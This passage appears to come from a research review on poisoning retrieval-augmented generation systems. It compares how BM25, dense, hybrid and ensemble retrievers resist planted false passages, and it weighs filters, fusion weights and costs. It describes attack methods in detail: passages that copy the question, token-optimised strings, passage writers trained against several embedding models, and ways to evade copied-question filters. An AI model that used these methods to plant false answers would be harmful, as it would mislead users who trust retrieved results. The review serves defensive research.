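An operator today would not choose the hybrid that Sung and colleagues tested, because it was much worse at ordinary search than BM25 alone. It fused BM25 with LSA, which is a poor search method on these collections. On SciFact, LSA had a ranking quality of 0.295, compared with 0.662 for BM25 and 0.713 for BGE-small, and the hybrid scored 0.465.

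A modern hybrid would probably not resist the copies any better. BGE-small returned a poisoned passage for every SciFact query, and BM25 put all five copies in its top ten every time. Passages that rank this well in both lists should nearly always remain in the results after fusion. The outcome on NFCorpus is less certain, because BM25 kept the copies out of the top ten for one query in eight, and a better embedding model might retrieve more of the same genuine documents as BM25 than LSA does.

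*SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared a dense retriever, BM25, a hybrid of BM25 and a neural embedding model, and the hybrid followed by a reranker, using 100 questions about Chinese news. One attack put the full question inside a fake safety warning that told the language model to refuse to answer. The dense retriever was more prone to this attack than the others, but changes in retrieval accuracy were largely the same across all four. The hybrid therefore gave no clear protection, although the accuracy measure combines finding genuine passages with avoiding poisoned ones, so it doesn't show how often the hybrid returned the warning.

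### BM25 against dense retrieval

Other studies attacked BM25 and dense retrieval separately. Their results can show whether BM25 is more resistant than dense retrieval, but not how well fusing them would resist the same attacks.

In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, each poisoned passage opens with the target question, followed by a paragraph that confidently states the false answer. The full attack, P³A, then changes about 1% of the characters to raise the passage's reranker score. The system retrieved 100 candidates, a reranker chose five, and the language model Llama 3 8B answered. For each dataset, the table gives the percentage of 500 questions for which the model gave the attacker's answer.

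| Attack and retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P³A, Contriever | 72.2 | 53.0 | 72.8 |
| P³A, BM25 | 48.6 | 44.4 | 67.6 |
| No character changes, Contriever | 63.0 | 40.6 | 73.2 |
| No character changes, BM25 | 40.8 | 35.0 | 64.4 |

BM25 reduced the attack's success by 23.6 percentage points on Natural Questions, but by only 8.6 on MS MARCO and 5.2 on HotpotQA. Misspelt query words can't explain the large drop on Natural Questions, because the attack's success fell by almost as much when it made no character changes.

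The paper attributes the difference to BM25's word matching, which responds less to the coherent meaning of the poisoned text. That may be part of the reason, but a passage containing the whole question should nearly always be among BM25's top 100. The difference may instead come from the genuine passages that BM25 passes to the reranker, some of which could be stronger competitors than those from Contriever. BM25's retrieval success rates would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them. If stronger genuine passages are the reason, a hybrid could gain some of the same benefit by adding good passages that dense retrieval misses.

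*Can It Reach the Generator?* tested seven attacks on product search, in which a seller edits a listing so that a language model will recommend the product. Only CORE-reason, whose text repeats the user's query several times, did consistently worse under BM25 than under dense retrieval. On the 55 queries that both retrievers shared, the edited listing ranked about 2.2 places higher after reranking under dense retrieval than under BM25. One possible reason is saturation, since BM25 gives little extra credit for the third or fourth repetition, while an embedding model has no such built-in limit.

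Even so, BM25 rarely filtered out CORE-reason. When the attacker edited a listing that originally ranked tenth, it stayed in BM25's top ten for 91.0% of queries and in the dense retriever's for 98.5%. A listing edited with an instruction to the language model that was identical for every product stayed in the top ten for only 50.5% of queries under BM25 and 68.0% under dense retrieval. Repeating the query strengthened the listing's match with it, while the generic instruction diluted that match. CORE-reason was also the only attack that did better when the system had to retrieve the listing than when the researchers put it directly into the reranker's input.

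Finding no significant differences for the other attacks is only weak evidence that the retrievers are equally exposed, because a comparison on 55 shared queries could easily miss a real gap of several percentage points. When the researchers combined all the comparisons, they found that attacks tended to do better under dense retrieval. This overall tendency was significant, and they attributed it almost entirely to CORE-reason.

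In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite genuine passages with false facts while keeping most of the keywords. When they poisoned 10% of a Natural Questions sample, the attack succeeded for 10.1% of queries under an ordinary dense retriever and for none under BM25. They counted an attack as successful only if the poisoned passage ranked above the genuine one and misled the model. Keeping roughly the same keywords gives an altered passage no particular advantage over the original in BM25, but copying the question does, so this result may not extend to passages that repeat the user's question.

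BM25 also found the genuine passage for only 7% of queries in that test, compared with 26% for the dense retriever. Kumar and colleagues describe the zero result as a limit of their attack rather than a defence, and they expect an attacker facing a hybrid to write passages for both retrievers. The same caution applies to the failed attacks in Thornton's keyword test, because the joint attack later succeeded.

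### Filtering out copied questions

A passage that repeats the question is easy to recognise, so an operator might leave the ranking unchanged and remove such passages afterwards. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a simple filter that slides along each retrieved passage and removes the passage if any stretch closely matches the question's sequence of words. With this filter, three attacks that copy the question, including the one by Zou and colleagues, produced the attacker's answer for fewer than 12% of questions on every dataset and language model tested. Jung and colleagues report that the filter had little effect on accuracy when there was no attack, since genuine documents rarely contain a user's whole question.

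This is a stronger result than any hybrid retrieval has achieved against copied questions. But the datasets (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO) consist mostly of questions several words long. If a user types only the name of a disease, many of the best documents will contain the entire query, and this kind of filter could remove them. The filter also depends on word order, which BM25 ignores and which has little effect on embeddings, so a passage that contains the question's words in a different order can pass the filter and still rank highly.

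Sung and colleagues tested a filter that ignores word order. It adds up the weights of the query words that a passage contains, with rare words counting more, and removes the passage if the total reaches a set share of the query's weight. With the threshold at 95%, the filter removed every full copy on both collections. Without an attack, it lowered the hybrid's ranking quality from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact and from 0.267 to 0.134 on NFCorpus. Short queries again seem to be the reason for the larger drop on NFCorpus, since a relevant document often contains every word of a two-word query.

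A strict threshold also misses passages that copy only part of the query, and a loose one makes ordinary search much worse. The table shows the results for poisoned passages that contain four words from the query.

| Filter removes passages with | Collection | Ranking quality without an attack | Queries with poison in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more of the query's weight | SciFact | 0.440 | 78.0% |
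| 95% or more of the query's weight | NFCorpus | 0.134 | 22.3% |
| 40% or more of the query's weight | SciFact | 0.082 | 5.3% |
| 40% or more of the query's weight | NFCorpus | 0.065 | 0.3% |

At the 40% threshold, the filter stops nearly all the partial copies, but ordinary ranking quality falls by 82% on SciFact and 76% on NFCorpus. Sung and colleagues found no threshold that worked well on both collections.

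Several other defences use the same kind of signal. According to *InceptionRAG* (2026), FilterRAG removes passages with an unusually high density of query-related words. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) removes texts whose embeddings are unusually similar to the query's. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) compute a BM25-style score for each passage that dense retrieval returns and remove those that score too low or too high. They treat a very low score as a sign that the passage is off-topic, and a very high one as a possible sign of a copied query or an optimised text.

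In a hybrid system, a filter that removes passages for matching the query's words too closely conflicts with fusion, which ranks passages higher for matching those words well. The two can work together only if genuine passages rarely match as closely as poisoned ones, which seems to be true for long questions but not for short ones.

Ranking near-duplicates lower doesn't solve the problem either. Sung and colleagues reordered the hybrid's results with maximal marginal relevance, a method that lowers the rank of passages similar to those already chosen. This improved ranking quality on SciFact under attack from 0.183 to 0.234, but didn't change the share of queries with a poisoned passage in the top ten on either collection. The method always starts with the highest-ranked passage, so if that passage is poisoned, it stays first.

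*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* describes a system that appends the user's question to every candidate passage before reranking, so a poisoned passage no longer gains an advantage by containing it. With a reranker trained only on ordinary questions and passages, this reduced the success rate of Zou and colleagues' query-copying attack on Natural Questions from 72.6% to 34.8%. Accuracy without an attack rose from 33.4% to 37.4%. But the paper's own poisoned passages, whose false text is more focused and authoritative, still produced the attacker's answer 63.0% of the time, even without the character changes.

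The same paper also tested rewording the user's question before retrieval, so that a passage copying the question would no longer match it exactly. P³A's success fell only from 72.2% to 63.8%. That test used Contriever, which can match a reworded question by its meaning. Rewording might reduce the attack's success more under BM25 if it replaced the rare words, but it would also make genuine passages with those words harder to find.

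An attacker can also leave the question out of the poisoned passages, as CamoDocs does. Jung and colleagues designed this attack to get past such filters. It mixes accurate text about the question with the false claim, and changes some words in the accurate part so that the poisoned passages don't resemble one another too closely. Across seven defences on HotpotQA, it produced the attacker's answer for an average of 61.8% of questions on GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding the question to the start of each passage made the attack more effective against several defences but much easier for the copied-question filter to catch.

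A filter can therefore force an attacker to stop copying the question, and BM25 might be more useful against the passages that remain. Jung and colleagues tested CamoDocs only on embedding models, so it is unknown how BM25 would rank its passages. The accurate text in these passages is about the target question and probably contains many of its words, and four words were often enough in the SciFact tests.

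## Do several embedding models together resist attack better than one?

An ensemble of embedding models should resist a passage optimised against only one of them, because such passages rarely work on other models. It offers much less protection against a passage that contains the user's question, because every model scores such a passage highly. An attacker can also optimise one passage against several models at once, and passages made this way have worked on retrievers that were not used in the optimisation.

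### Two fused models and a copied question

*RIPRAG* (Lv, Jin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test, with attacks on two question-answering systems. In the simpler one, Contriever fetched ten times as many passages as the system needed, and a reranker chose among them. The other system searched with two newer embedding models, Qwen3-0.6B and BGE-M3, merged the results with RRF, and used the same reranker. Four language models were used, one at a time, to write the answers.

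One of the attacks was Zou and colleagues' query-copying passage. With one such passage per question on Natural Questions and GLM4-9B as the language model, the simpler system gave the attacker's answer to 35% of questions and the fused one to 29%. The rate fell from 46% to 39% with InternLM2.5-7B and from 26% to 23% with DeepSeek-V3.2, and stayed at 32% with Qwen3-8B. The other two datasets don't show even this small benefit. The rates in the table are averages over the four language models.

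| Attack, one passage per question | Dataset | Contriever | Qwen3 and BGE-M3, fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied question | Natural Questions | 34.8 | 30.8 |
| Copied question | HotpotQA | 52.0 | 51.5 |
| Copied question | MS MARCO | 25.0 | 26.0 |
| Optimised for Contriever | Natural Questions | 28.0 | 23.5 |
| Optimised for Contriever | HotpotQA | 51.0 | 50.0 |
| Optimised for Contriever | MS MARCO | 20.0 | 17.3 |
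| RIPRAG | Natural Questions | 72.0 | 71.0 |
| RIPRAG | HotpotQA | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| RIPRAG | MS MARCO | 65.0 | 67.5 |

Across all three datasets, the copied question succeeded 37% of the time on the simpler system and 36% on the fused one. This is roughly the result to expect from fusion, since a copied question should rank near the top for both Qwen3 and BGE-M3.

However, the comparison can't show how much the second embedding model contributed. For the fused system, Lv and colleagues replaced Contriever with two other models, Qwen3 and BGE-M3, instead of adding a model to it, and they tested neither of the two alone. Both systems also had a reranker, which could hide a difference between the lists it received, and the paper doesn't make clear whether reranking came before or after fusion.

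Answer success is also an imperfect measure of resistance at retrieval, because a single false passage, once retrieved, still has to compete with the genuine ones in the language model's input. On the simpler system, using three copies per question instead of one raised answer success on Natural Questions from an average of 35% to 50%. Some of the failures with one passage may therefore have happened after retrieval, where an extra embedding model makes no difference.

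Lv and colleagues also tested passages in which text optimised for Contriever replaced the copied question. On the fused system, these did worse than plain copies in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and language model, averaging 30% against 36%. They also did worse on the simpler system, at 33% against 37%, even though its retriever was Contriever and neither member of the ensemble is. The ensemble therefore widened the gap only from about four percentage points to six. Most of the disadvantage must come from something the two systems share, such as the reranker or the language model's reaction to garbled text.

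### An attack that learns from the system's answers

Lv and colleagues designed an attack that doesn't require knowledge of the system's parts, including how many embedding models it uses. A small language model writes a poisoned passage, and the attacker adds it to the collection and asks the target question. Reinforcement learning then trains the small model to write more passages like those that produced the false answer.

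On average, the attack succeeded about as often on the fused system (74%) as on the simpler one (73%). With GLM4-9B on HotpotQA, it succeeded on every question. Between the simpler system and the fused one, the success rate rose from 72% to 94% with GLM4-9B on Natural Questions but fell from 89% to 62% with InternLM2.5-7B, so the averages may hide a lot of noise from training.

Lv and colleagues describe success or failure as the only information the attacker gets from the system. But the small model also learns from a second signal, which the attacker can compute without the system. This signal rewards a passage for matching the question's words under BM25, up to a cap, and for containing the false answer, and it proved essential. The table shows the results of removing each signal, in tests on the simpler system with three passages per question and Qwen3-8B writing the answers.

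| Training signal | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 72 | 82 | 78 |
| Word match only | 48 | 76 | 20 |
| Success or failure only | 9 | 24 | 6 |
| Copied question, no training | 52 | 75 | 48 |

Without the reward for matching words, the attack almost never worked, probably because early passages failed every time and gave the small model nothing to learn from. With only that reward, the attack did no better than simply copying the question when tested on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and did much worse on MS MARCO. Adding feedback from the real system gained 6 to 58 points.

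Much of that gain probably came after retrieval. The example passage that Lv and colleagues print repeats the whole question, states which answer the language model should give, and then supports that false answer with an absurd comparison of dates. The repeated question gets the passage retrieved, and the rest influences the model's answer. An ensemble can't do much about either part, although a filter for copied questions might catch this example.

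Lv and colleagues estimate that training for the attack takes hundreds to thousands of rounds of adding passages and asking questions, which could hit a rate limit or alert whoever monitors the system. The attack is more plausible against a service that indexes new public text quickly and answers anyone's questions than against a company's internal search.

### Many votes from one model

Merging several rankings helps only if the same passage doesn't fool most of them. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of how merging can go wrong. It compares its defence, RAGPart, with a method it calls naive combination. Both methods use a single embedding model and combine fragments of the same document, so the comparison doesn't involve combining retrievers, as the name might suggest.

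Both methods split each document into N fragments and form every combination of k fragments. Each set of combinations produces its own ranked list, and the system keeps the documents that appear in the most lists. The naive method joins the text of the k fragments and embeds it. RAGPart embeds each fragment separately and averages the k vectors.

Suppose a document has five fragments, the system uses combinations of three, and two of the fragments contain the attacker's optimised text. Of the ten possible combinations, one contains no poisoned fragments, six contain one, and three contain both. If one poisoned fragment is enough to get a combination retrieved, the poison gets nine of the ten votes. RAGPart's analysis assumes that averaging dilutes a single poisoned fragment, so a combination fails only if it contains both. Under that assumption, the poison gets three votes.

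In general, with n poisoned fragments and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the poison stays in the minority when

naive: C(N, k) − C(N − n, k) < ½ C(N, k)

RAGPart: C(N, k) − C(N − n, k) − n × C(N − n, k − 1) < ½ C(N, k)

The extra term in the second line is the number of combinations with exactly one poisoned fragment. RAGPart's whole theoretical advantage comes from that term, so it depends on the assumption that one poisoned fragment isn't enough. The derivation doesn't prove this assumption, and Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually long vector could violate it.

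Their experiments agree with the theory. They tested four embedding models (Contriever, ANCE, multilingual E5 and GTE-large) on Natural Questions and a collection of 57,638 financial texts, against four kinds of attack, including token replacement and copied questions. Majority voting over naive combinations failed against all four attacks, while RAGPart substantially reduced the success of each. The naive method did better when a document had to appear in every list, but this rule also removed many more genuine documents.

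The attacks in this test added a little optimised or copied text to randomly chosen documents, so most of each document was irrelevant to the question and diluted the poison. A document entirely about the question avoids this dilution. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a text that names Berlin as the capital of France, which they say their defences cannot stop.

The failure of the naive method is the more useful result for an embedding ensemble. Its ten lists were not independent checks, because the same few words could compromise nearly all of them. Separate embedding models differ more than ten views of a document through one model do, but a majority vote among them has the same flaw if they all respond to the same words in a passage.

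### Optimising for several models at once

The most direct attack on an ensemble looks for a passage p that maximises a weighted sum of its similarities to the question q:

w₁ × sim₁(q, p) + w₂ × sim₂(q, p) + … + wₘ × simₘ(q, p)

Here sim₁ is the similarity that the first model computes, w₁ is its weight, and m is the number of models. A system that adds similarity scores with the same weights ranks passages by exactly this sum. The sum matches an RRF ranking less closely, because a passage could get a high sum mostly from one model, and its RRF score would then benefit from a high place in only one list.

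An attacker who knows the question can already do well by copying it into the passage. They need joint optimisation mainly to avoid an obvious copy, to use fewer words, or to cover questions they can't predict. Covering unpredictable questions should be the hardest of these. Zhong and colleagues' attack pushes a passage towards the middle of a cluster of questions, and a joint version would have to approach the middle of a different cluster in each model's vector space. An ensemble is probably most useful against that attack, but the joint attacks with published results start from a known question.

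The usual way to optimise text is to replace tokens using one model's gradients and vocabulary. This is difficult to do against several models at once if their tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens, have different vocabularies. The models split the same sentence into different tokens, so they share no list of positions or replacements over which to add up the gradients. Many older English embedding models share BERT's vocabulary, so an attacker doesn't face this problem with them, but BGE-M3 and Qwen3 use neither BERT's vocabulary nor each other's.

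Differences in how the models tokenize text hinder gradient-based attacks but are not a real defence. A search that doesn't use gradients can treat each candidate as ordinary text, let each model tokenize it separately, and add up the scores.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* shows how strong such a search can be, although it attacks one model at a time. The search chooses tokens to put in front of a malicious text. It keeps a probability for each token at each position, uses these to draw thousands of strings, and then shifts the probabilities towards the tokens in the best-scoring strings.

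The malicious text was unrelated to the questions and never reached the top five without the added tokens. With three tokens, it reached the top five for an average of 28% of questions across the eleven datasets. This rose to 63% with five tokens and 94% with ten. On a set of finance questions, the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time against most of eight embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. Larger and newer models were no safer than smaller and older ones.

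Another of the paper's tests suggests how the search might perform against an ensemble. Rewording the user's question before retrieval lowered the attack's success by less than ten percentage points on most datasets. When the attacker optimised a string for several wordings at once, its success returned to the original level or higher. The search can therefore optimise for an average over several targets. Attacking several models at once is a harder version of the same problem, because different wordings of a question have nearby vectors within one model, but the vector spaces of different models are not connected in this way.

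Each extra model adds to the attacker's time or fees. Attacking one question took up to 150,000 requests to the embedding model, which took 1.6 minutes for Contriever, 2.3 for GTE and 7.6 for Qwen3-0.6B on a single high-end graphics processor. On commercial services, the requests cost $0.21 for OpenAI's model and $0.76 for Alibaba's. If a joint search needed no more candidates than a separate one, attacking the three open models together would take about 11.5 minutes, and attacking the two commercial ones would cost $0.97. A string that has to work against every model might need a longer search or more tokens, but the paper doesn't test this. Even a tenfold increase would be practical for an attacker interested in a particular question.

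An attacker who doesn't know which models a system combines could train one model to imitate the combination. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* (2023) treats a retriever and a reranker as one unit. The attacker sends questions, records the final ranking, and trains a single new embedding model to score the top results above the others. *SentAttack* (2026) similarly trains its substitute model from ranked lists. An ensemble also returns one ranked list, so the method should work on ensembles too.

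Training a substitute may not take much data. *The Silent Saboteur* (2025) does it in two stages. The first used 6,837 questions, but 20 samples were enough for the second, which teaches the substitute to tell apart documents near the top of the list. As with a single model, though, the substitute may not match the target on strange text, so imitation seems more promising for attackers who write fluent passages than for those who use gibberish.

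### Training a passage writer on three models

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, optimised against several embedding models together. They trained a small language model to write a poisoned text of at most 40 tokens for any given question and false answer. Part of the model's reward was the text's average cosine similarity to the question under three embedding models, BGE-small, MiniLM and Contriever, and another part was based on the word-frequency half of the BM25 formula. The rest rewarded text that misled a stand-in language model, stayed effective when the question was reworded or the text was cut in two, and read fluently.

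They then hid one such text per question in a longer document and tested six retrievers. Three were the embedding models used in training, and the others were E5-base, BM25 and an open-source hybrid search engine. All six retrieved the poisoned text almost every time. In the default setting, BGE-small retrieved the top three chunks from a collection about Harry Potter. The poisoned text was always among them, and the language model gave the false answer to 88% of the questions.

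To test whether using three models mattered, Hu and colleagues also trained versions of the writer on each model alone. These versions had higher answer success mainly against systems that used the same model. Training on all three raised success against each of them and against E5-base, BM25 and the hybrid engine. Using several models therefore helps the attacker in the same way as it helps the defender, by removing passages that depend on the peculiarities of one model. The passages that remain are more likely to work against other systems.

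BM25 was not entirely "unseen", because the writer's training reward included its word-frequency component. A hybrid engine that combines word matching with embeddings would not be entirely unseen either. The remaining retriever, E5-base, is an English model based on BERT, like the three used in training. The retrieval tests didn't include a multilingual model such as BGE-M3, a retriever built on a large language model, or a commercial service. Near-perfect retrieval across the tested retrievers therefore doesn't show that the texts would work equally well on a more varied group.

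The texts also repeat the question's main words, which would help with any retriever. For a question about which house now has the Quaffle, the ball in Harry Potter's sport, the printed example uses "currently in possession of" and "Quaffle" twice each in three short sentences. A plain copy of the question might have done nearly as well in retrieval. Access to several models was not enough by itself. Hu and colleagues gave the same three models to two other attacks, *Joint-GCG* and PR-Attack, and the search systems retrieved their passages less reliably.

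They report that in another test, removing the retrieval reward lowered the retrieval rate from 100% to 66%, while removing the reward for misleading the language model lowered it to 5%. One would expect the opposite, so the labels may have been swapped. If they were, the texts' retrieval depends almost entirely on the retrieval reward.

Hu and colleagues tested embedding models only one at a time. But a passage that reaches the top three with each of several models should also rank near the top when RRF merges their lists. To attack several models at once, the attacker needs the extra embedding models only during training, after which the writer produces each new passage in a single step. The writer kept much of its effect on questions it had not trained on. Answer success on a set of news questions fell from 83% to 74%, and a writer trained only on Harry Potter questions reached 78% on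 the same news questions.

Earlier research on image recognition produced similar results. In 2017, Warren He and colleagues combined several weak defences against altered images and found that an attacker who targeted the whole combination could still fool it with small changes. Others responded by training the members of an ensemble to make different mistakes. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated one of these ensembles, along with a dozen other published defences, by adapting an attack to each. Joint optimisation is harder for text, because an attacker can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a whole word. However, an attacker on a search system starts with a copied question that already suits every model, an advantage that image attackers lacked.

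### Does the number of models matter, or how different they are?

More models help only if they don't all return the same poisoned passages. Suppose an attacker optimises a passage for one model in an ensemble, and that model always returns it. Suppose also that the other models all have the same chance of returning it, independently of one another. The table shows the chance that a majority of the models return it.

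| Number of models | 1% transfer | 10% transfer | 75% transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 19% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 5% | 95% |
| 7 | 0.002% | 2% | 96% |

Each pair of extra models strengthens the defence considerably when attacks rarely transfer between models, but extra models weaken it slightly when transfer is common, because a majority of them will probably fail together.

Passages optimised against one embedding model transfer to others at widely varying rates. Li and colleagues found rates near zero for token-replacement passages. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, strings optimised for Qwen3-0.6B worked on OpenAI's model for 10% of the finance questions. *MIRAGE* reports a 75.1% transfer rate to BGE-M3 for fluent documents refined using one of OpenAI's embedding models. So how much an ensemble helps depends more on the kind of passage than on the number of models.

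The benefit of an ensemble also depends on which models the operator chooses. The strings in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* transferred well among four Qwen models, three open ones of different sizes and Alibaba's commercial service. An ensemble of those four would behave much like a single model. In Li and colleagues' tests of newer models, by contrast, token-replacement passages failed to transfer even between retrievers from the same family. The newer search in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* targets one question at a time and often finds that question's main words. For a question about a fantasy series with enslaved worlds and alien species, one string included "Series", "Worlds", "enslaved", "Alien" and "Fantasy".

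Shared words can't explain everything, because the strings made for Qwen3-0.6B would then have done better on OpenAI's model. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI's model is more sensitive to word order. When the attacker scattered a string's tokens through the malicious text, GTE and Qwen3-4B still returned the text for more than 90% of questions, but OpenAI's model did so for only 6%. Moving an intact string from the start of the text to the twentieth position also lowered its success on OpenAI's model from 80% to almost nothing, while most other models still returned the text at least half the time.

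Transfer in the other direction was much stronger. Strings optimised for OpenAI's model succeeded 74% of the time on average across the eight models, and more than 60% on every one except Contriever. A model that responds to both words and their order may be harder to attack, so a string that works on it also works on models that respond mostly to words. The paper doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, pairing OpenAI's model with a Qwen model would stop many passages made for the Qwen model but few made for OpenAI's, and an attacker would do well to start with OpenAI's model. Sensitivity to word order isn't a lasting defence either, since the attack still reached 60% on OpenAI's model when the attacker optimised the string for the end of the text.

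Embedding models differ least on fluent, on-topic text. *MIRAGE* built false documents with feedback from BGE-M3 and tested them on Qwen3-8B, using biomedical questions that the attacker had not seen. The simplest version, with no optimisation, reached the top five results for 47.2% of questions. Organising the document around the source's factual claims and adding guessed questions raised this to 65.6%. Rewriting the document to score higher with BGE-M3 then raised the rate on Qwen3-8B to 74.2%.

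At most 8.6 percentage points of that success therefore came from optimising against a different embedding model. Most of it came from writing about the subject in words users might choose, and any good retriever should rank such passages highly. In the same test, Qwen3-8B never returned passages from an attack that optimises strings of tokens, and it returned passages from DIGA for 0.8% of questions. An ensemble would add little protection against those two attacks, because a single modern model already resisted them.

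These transfer rates set a minimum for how often two models fail on the same queries, though as averages they don't show the actual overlap. In *SilentRetrieval*, the passages made for Contriever reached its top ten for 84.6% of queries and DPR's for 72.8%. If both figures cover the same queries, the two models must have both returned the poisoned passage for at least 57.4% of them, since the rates add up to 157.4%. For Contriever and Cohere's commercial model, which resisted these passages best, the minimum is 41.8%. The real overlap could be much higher.

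There is reason to expect it to be higher. Questions that the collection covers poorly are the easiest to attack, and the shortage of good matches affects every model in an ensemble. On such questions, the models are likely to return the same poisoned passage even if their vocabularies and training differ, so the independence assumed in the table above no longer holds.

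## How should a combined retriever be set up, and what does it cost?

A sensible starting point is to combine BM25 with one strong embedding model at roughly equal weights, merging at least 100 passages from each. Adding BM25 to dense retrieval takes a few milliseconds per query. The larger drawback is that fusion makes the results worse for some queries even when it improves the average. No settings will keep out a poisoned passage that ranks highly with both retrievers.

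### When fusion makes search worse

Chauhan and Agarwal measured this loss, which they call the fusion tax, on seven public datasets. For each query:

fusion tax = ranking quality of the better retriever − ranking quality after fusion

Chauhan and Agarwal measured ranking quality as nDCG@10. A positive tax means that one retriever alone would have done better, but an operator can't know in advance which one. They therefore also compared fusion with always using dense retrieval, which was stronger on average on every dataset. The table gives average ranking quality with BGE-small as the embedding model. The last three columns use weighted score fusion, where α is the weight of dense retrieval.

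| Dataset | BM25 | Dense | RRF | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.665 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.711 | 0.727 | 0.731 |
| FiQA | 0.236 | 0.385 | 0.367 | 0.316 | 0.389 | 0.409 |
| NFCorpus | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.356 | 0.355 |
| ArguAna | 0.414 | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.603 |
| SciDocs | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.200 | 0.207 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.801 | 0.708 | 0.748 | 0.717 |
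| Quora | 0.789 | 0.888 | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.888 | 0.900 |

At α = 0.7, fusion beat dense retrieval on every dataset, by 0.008 to 0.051. But it did worse on 8% to 21% of queries, losing an average of 0.04 to 0.21 on them. On ArguAna, a set of arguments, 19% of queries lost an average of 0.213 and 22% gained an average of 0.221, so large gains and losses almost cancelled out. Fusion did worse than the better retriever for each query on 13% to 48% of queries.

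RRF did worse than dense retrieval for 15% to 33% of queries, and its average was lower on five of the seven datasets.

Fusion mostly harmed the order of the results, and pushed relevant documents out of the top ten for only 1% to 7% of queries. A language model that reads all ten passages might therefore answer almost as well, while one that reads only three could do worse. Chauhan and Agarwal did not test the answers.

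Even with a stronger embedding model, Qwen3-0.6B from 2025, fusion at α = 0.7 did worse than the better retriever on 14% to 43% of queries. On ArguAna, fusion lowered the average score from 0.674 to 0.638 because BM25 was much weaker than Qwen3 there.

The performance gap between the two retrievers is the best guide to how well fusion will work on a collection. Where dense retrieval led BM25 by about 0.04 or more, α = 0.7 was the best of the fusion settings in the table. On NFCorpus and TREC-COVID, where the lead was about 0.01, RRF did better, although TREC-COVID has just 50 queries. Chauhan and Agarwal suggest measuring the gap on 200 to 400 representative queries with human relevance judgements. With 200 queries, the margin of error is about 0.02 to 0.05, so measuring a small gap takes a larger sample.

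Predicting the outcome for a single query is much harder. Chauhan and Agarwal trained a classifier on 17 features, including the query's length, the rarity of its words and the overlap between the two lists. Given one query that fusion harmed and one that it didn't, the classifier picked out the harmed one 63% of the time on the dataset it was trained on and 59% of the time on a new dataset. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The features change meaning between datasets. For example, a clear lead for the first dense result indicated low risk on Quora but high risk on TREC-COVID. When Chauhan and Agarwal used similar predictions to switch some queries to dense retrieval, the results on a new dataset were never better than with a fixed α of 0.7.

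Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Blend*, found similar losses with a stronger embedding model, BGE-M3. On at least five of their 11 datasets, merging BM25 and dense retrieval with RRF did worse than the better of the two alone. They call this the "weakest link" effect. On a set of short argument queries, BM25 scored 0.650, dense retrieval 0.390 and the combination 0.604. Rescoring the merged candidates with a model that compares texts token by token beat the better single retriever on nine of the 11 datasets.

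BM25 is sometimes the stronger retriever. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared it with dense retrieval on about 150 questions of the kind asked inside a company. When each supplied ten documents, BM25 scored 82% to 83% and dense retrieval 67% to 70%. The questions contained exact terms, and the collection included documents that were close in meaning but factually wrong. BM25 kept its lead when the researchers reworded the questions. In a collection like this, an α of 0.7 would give most of the weight to dense retrieval, the weaker of the two.

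### Weights and the fusion rule

A low α protects against passages optimised only for embeddings but favours passages stuffed with keywords, and a high α does the reverse. No single value is best against both attacks, so equal weights are a reasonable compromise for an operator who doesn't know which to expect.

In the table, this compromise appears to reduce ranking quality only slightly. Lowering α from 0.7 to 0.5 reduced it by at most 0.031, on ArguAna, and raised it by the same amount on TREC-COVID. Fusion matched or beat dense retrieval on six of the seven datasets at 0.5, but fell below it on five at 0.3.

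Thornton recommends an α of 0.5 or lower but did not measure the effect on search quality. The quality results are a reason not to go below 0.5, and the attack results showed no need to. These values apply only when the system rescales each retriever's scores using the lowest and highest scores in its list.

With equal weights, weighted score fusion ranked relevant documents better than RRF on five of the seven datasets, though RRF was clearly better on TREC-COVID. RRF is more secure in one respect: it uses only ranks, so a passage with an extreme similarity score gains no more than one that narrowly ranks first. None of the experiments described so far tested both rules against the same poisoned passages. Until one does, an operator can reasonably choose between them by search quality, as long as they avoid weighted fusion of raw dot products, which a very long vector can dominate.

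### How many passages to merge

Wang and colleagues merged ten passages from each retriever by default to balance quality and speed. Ten is a poor choice for defence because two lists that short may share too few genuine passages to push a poisoned one down the merged ranking.

Chauhan and Agarwal merged lists of 100 results, as did Sung and colleagues. The merging itself took less than 0.1 milliseconds in Chauhan and Agarwal's tests. Lengthening the lists won't repair the loss of quality from a weak retriever, as Wang and colleagues found.

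The compute a reranker needs grows with the number of passages it processes, which limits how many the system can keep after merging. An operator can still merge long lists and rerank only the top-ranked passages. Sung and colleagues' system similarly merged 100 passages from each retriever and kept 50 for its final stage.

### Which retrievers to combine

Both retrievers should perform well on the collection, and for security they should also respond to different features of a text. BM25 meets the second condition well against gibberish made for an embedding model, but the operator has to test it on their own queries to find out whether it meets the first.

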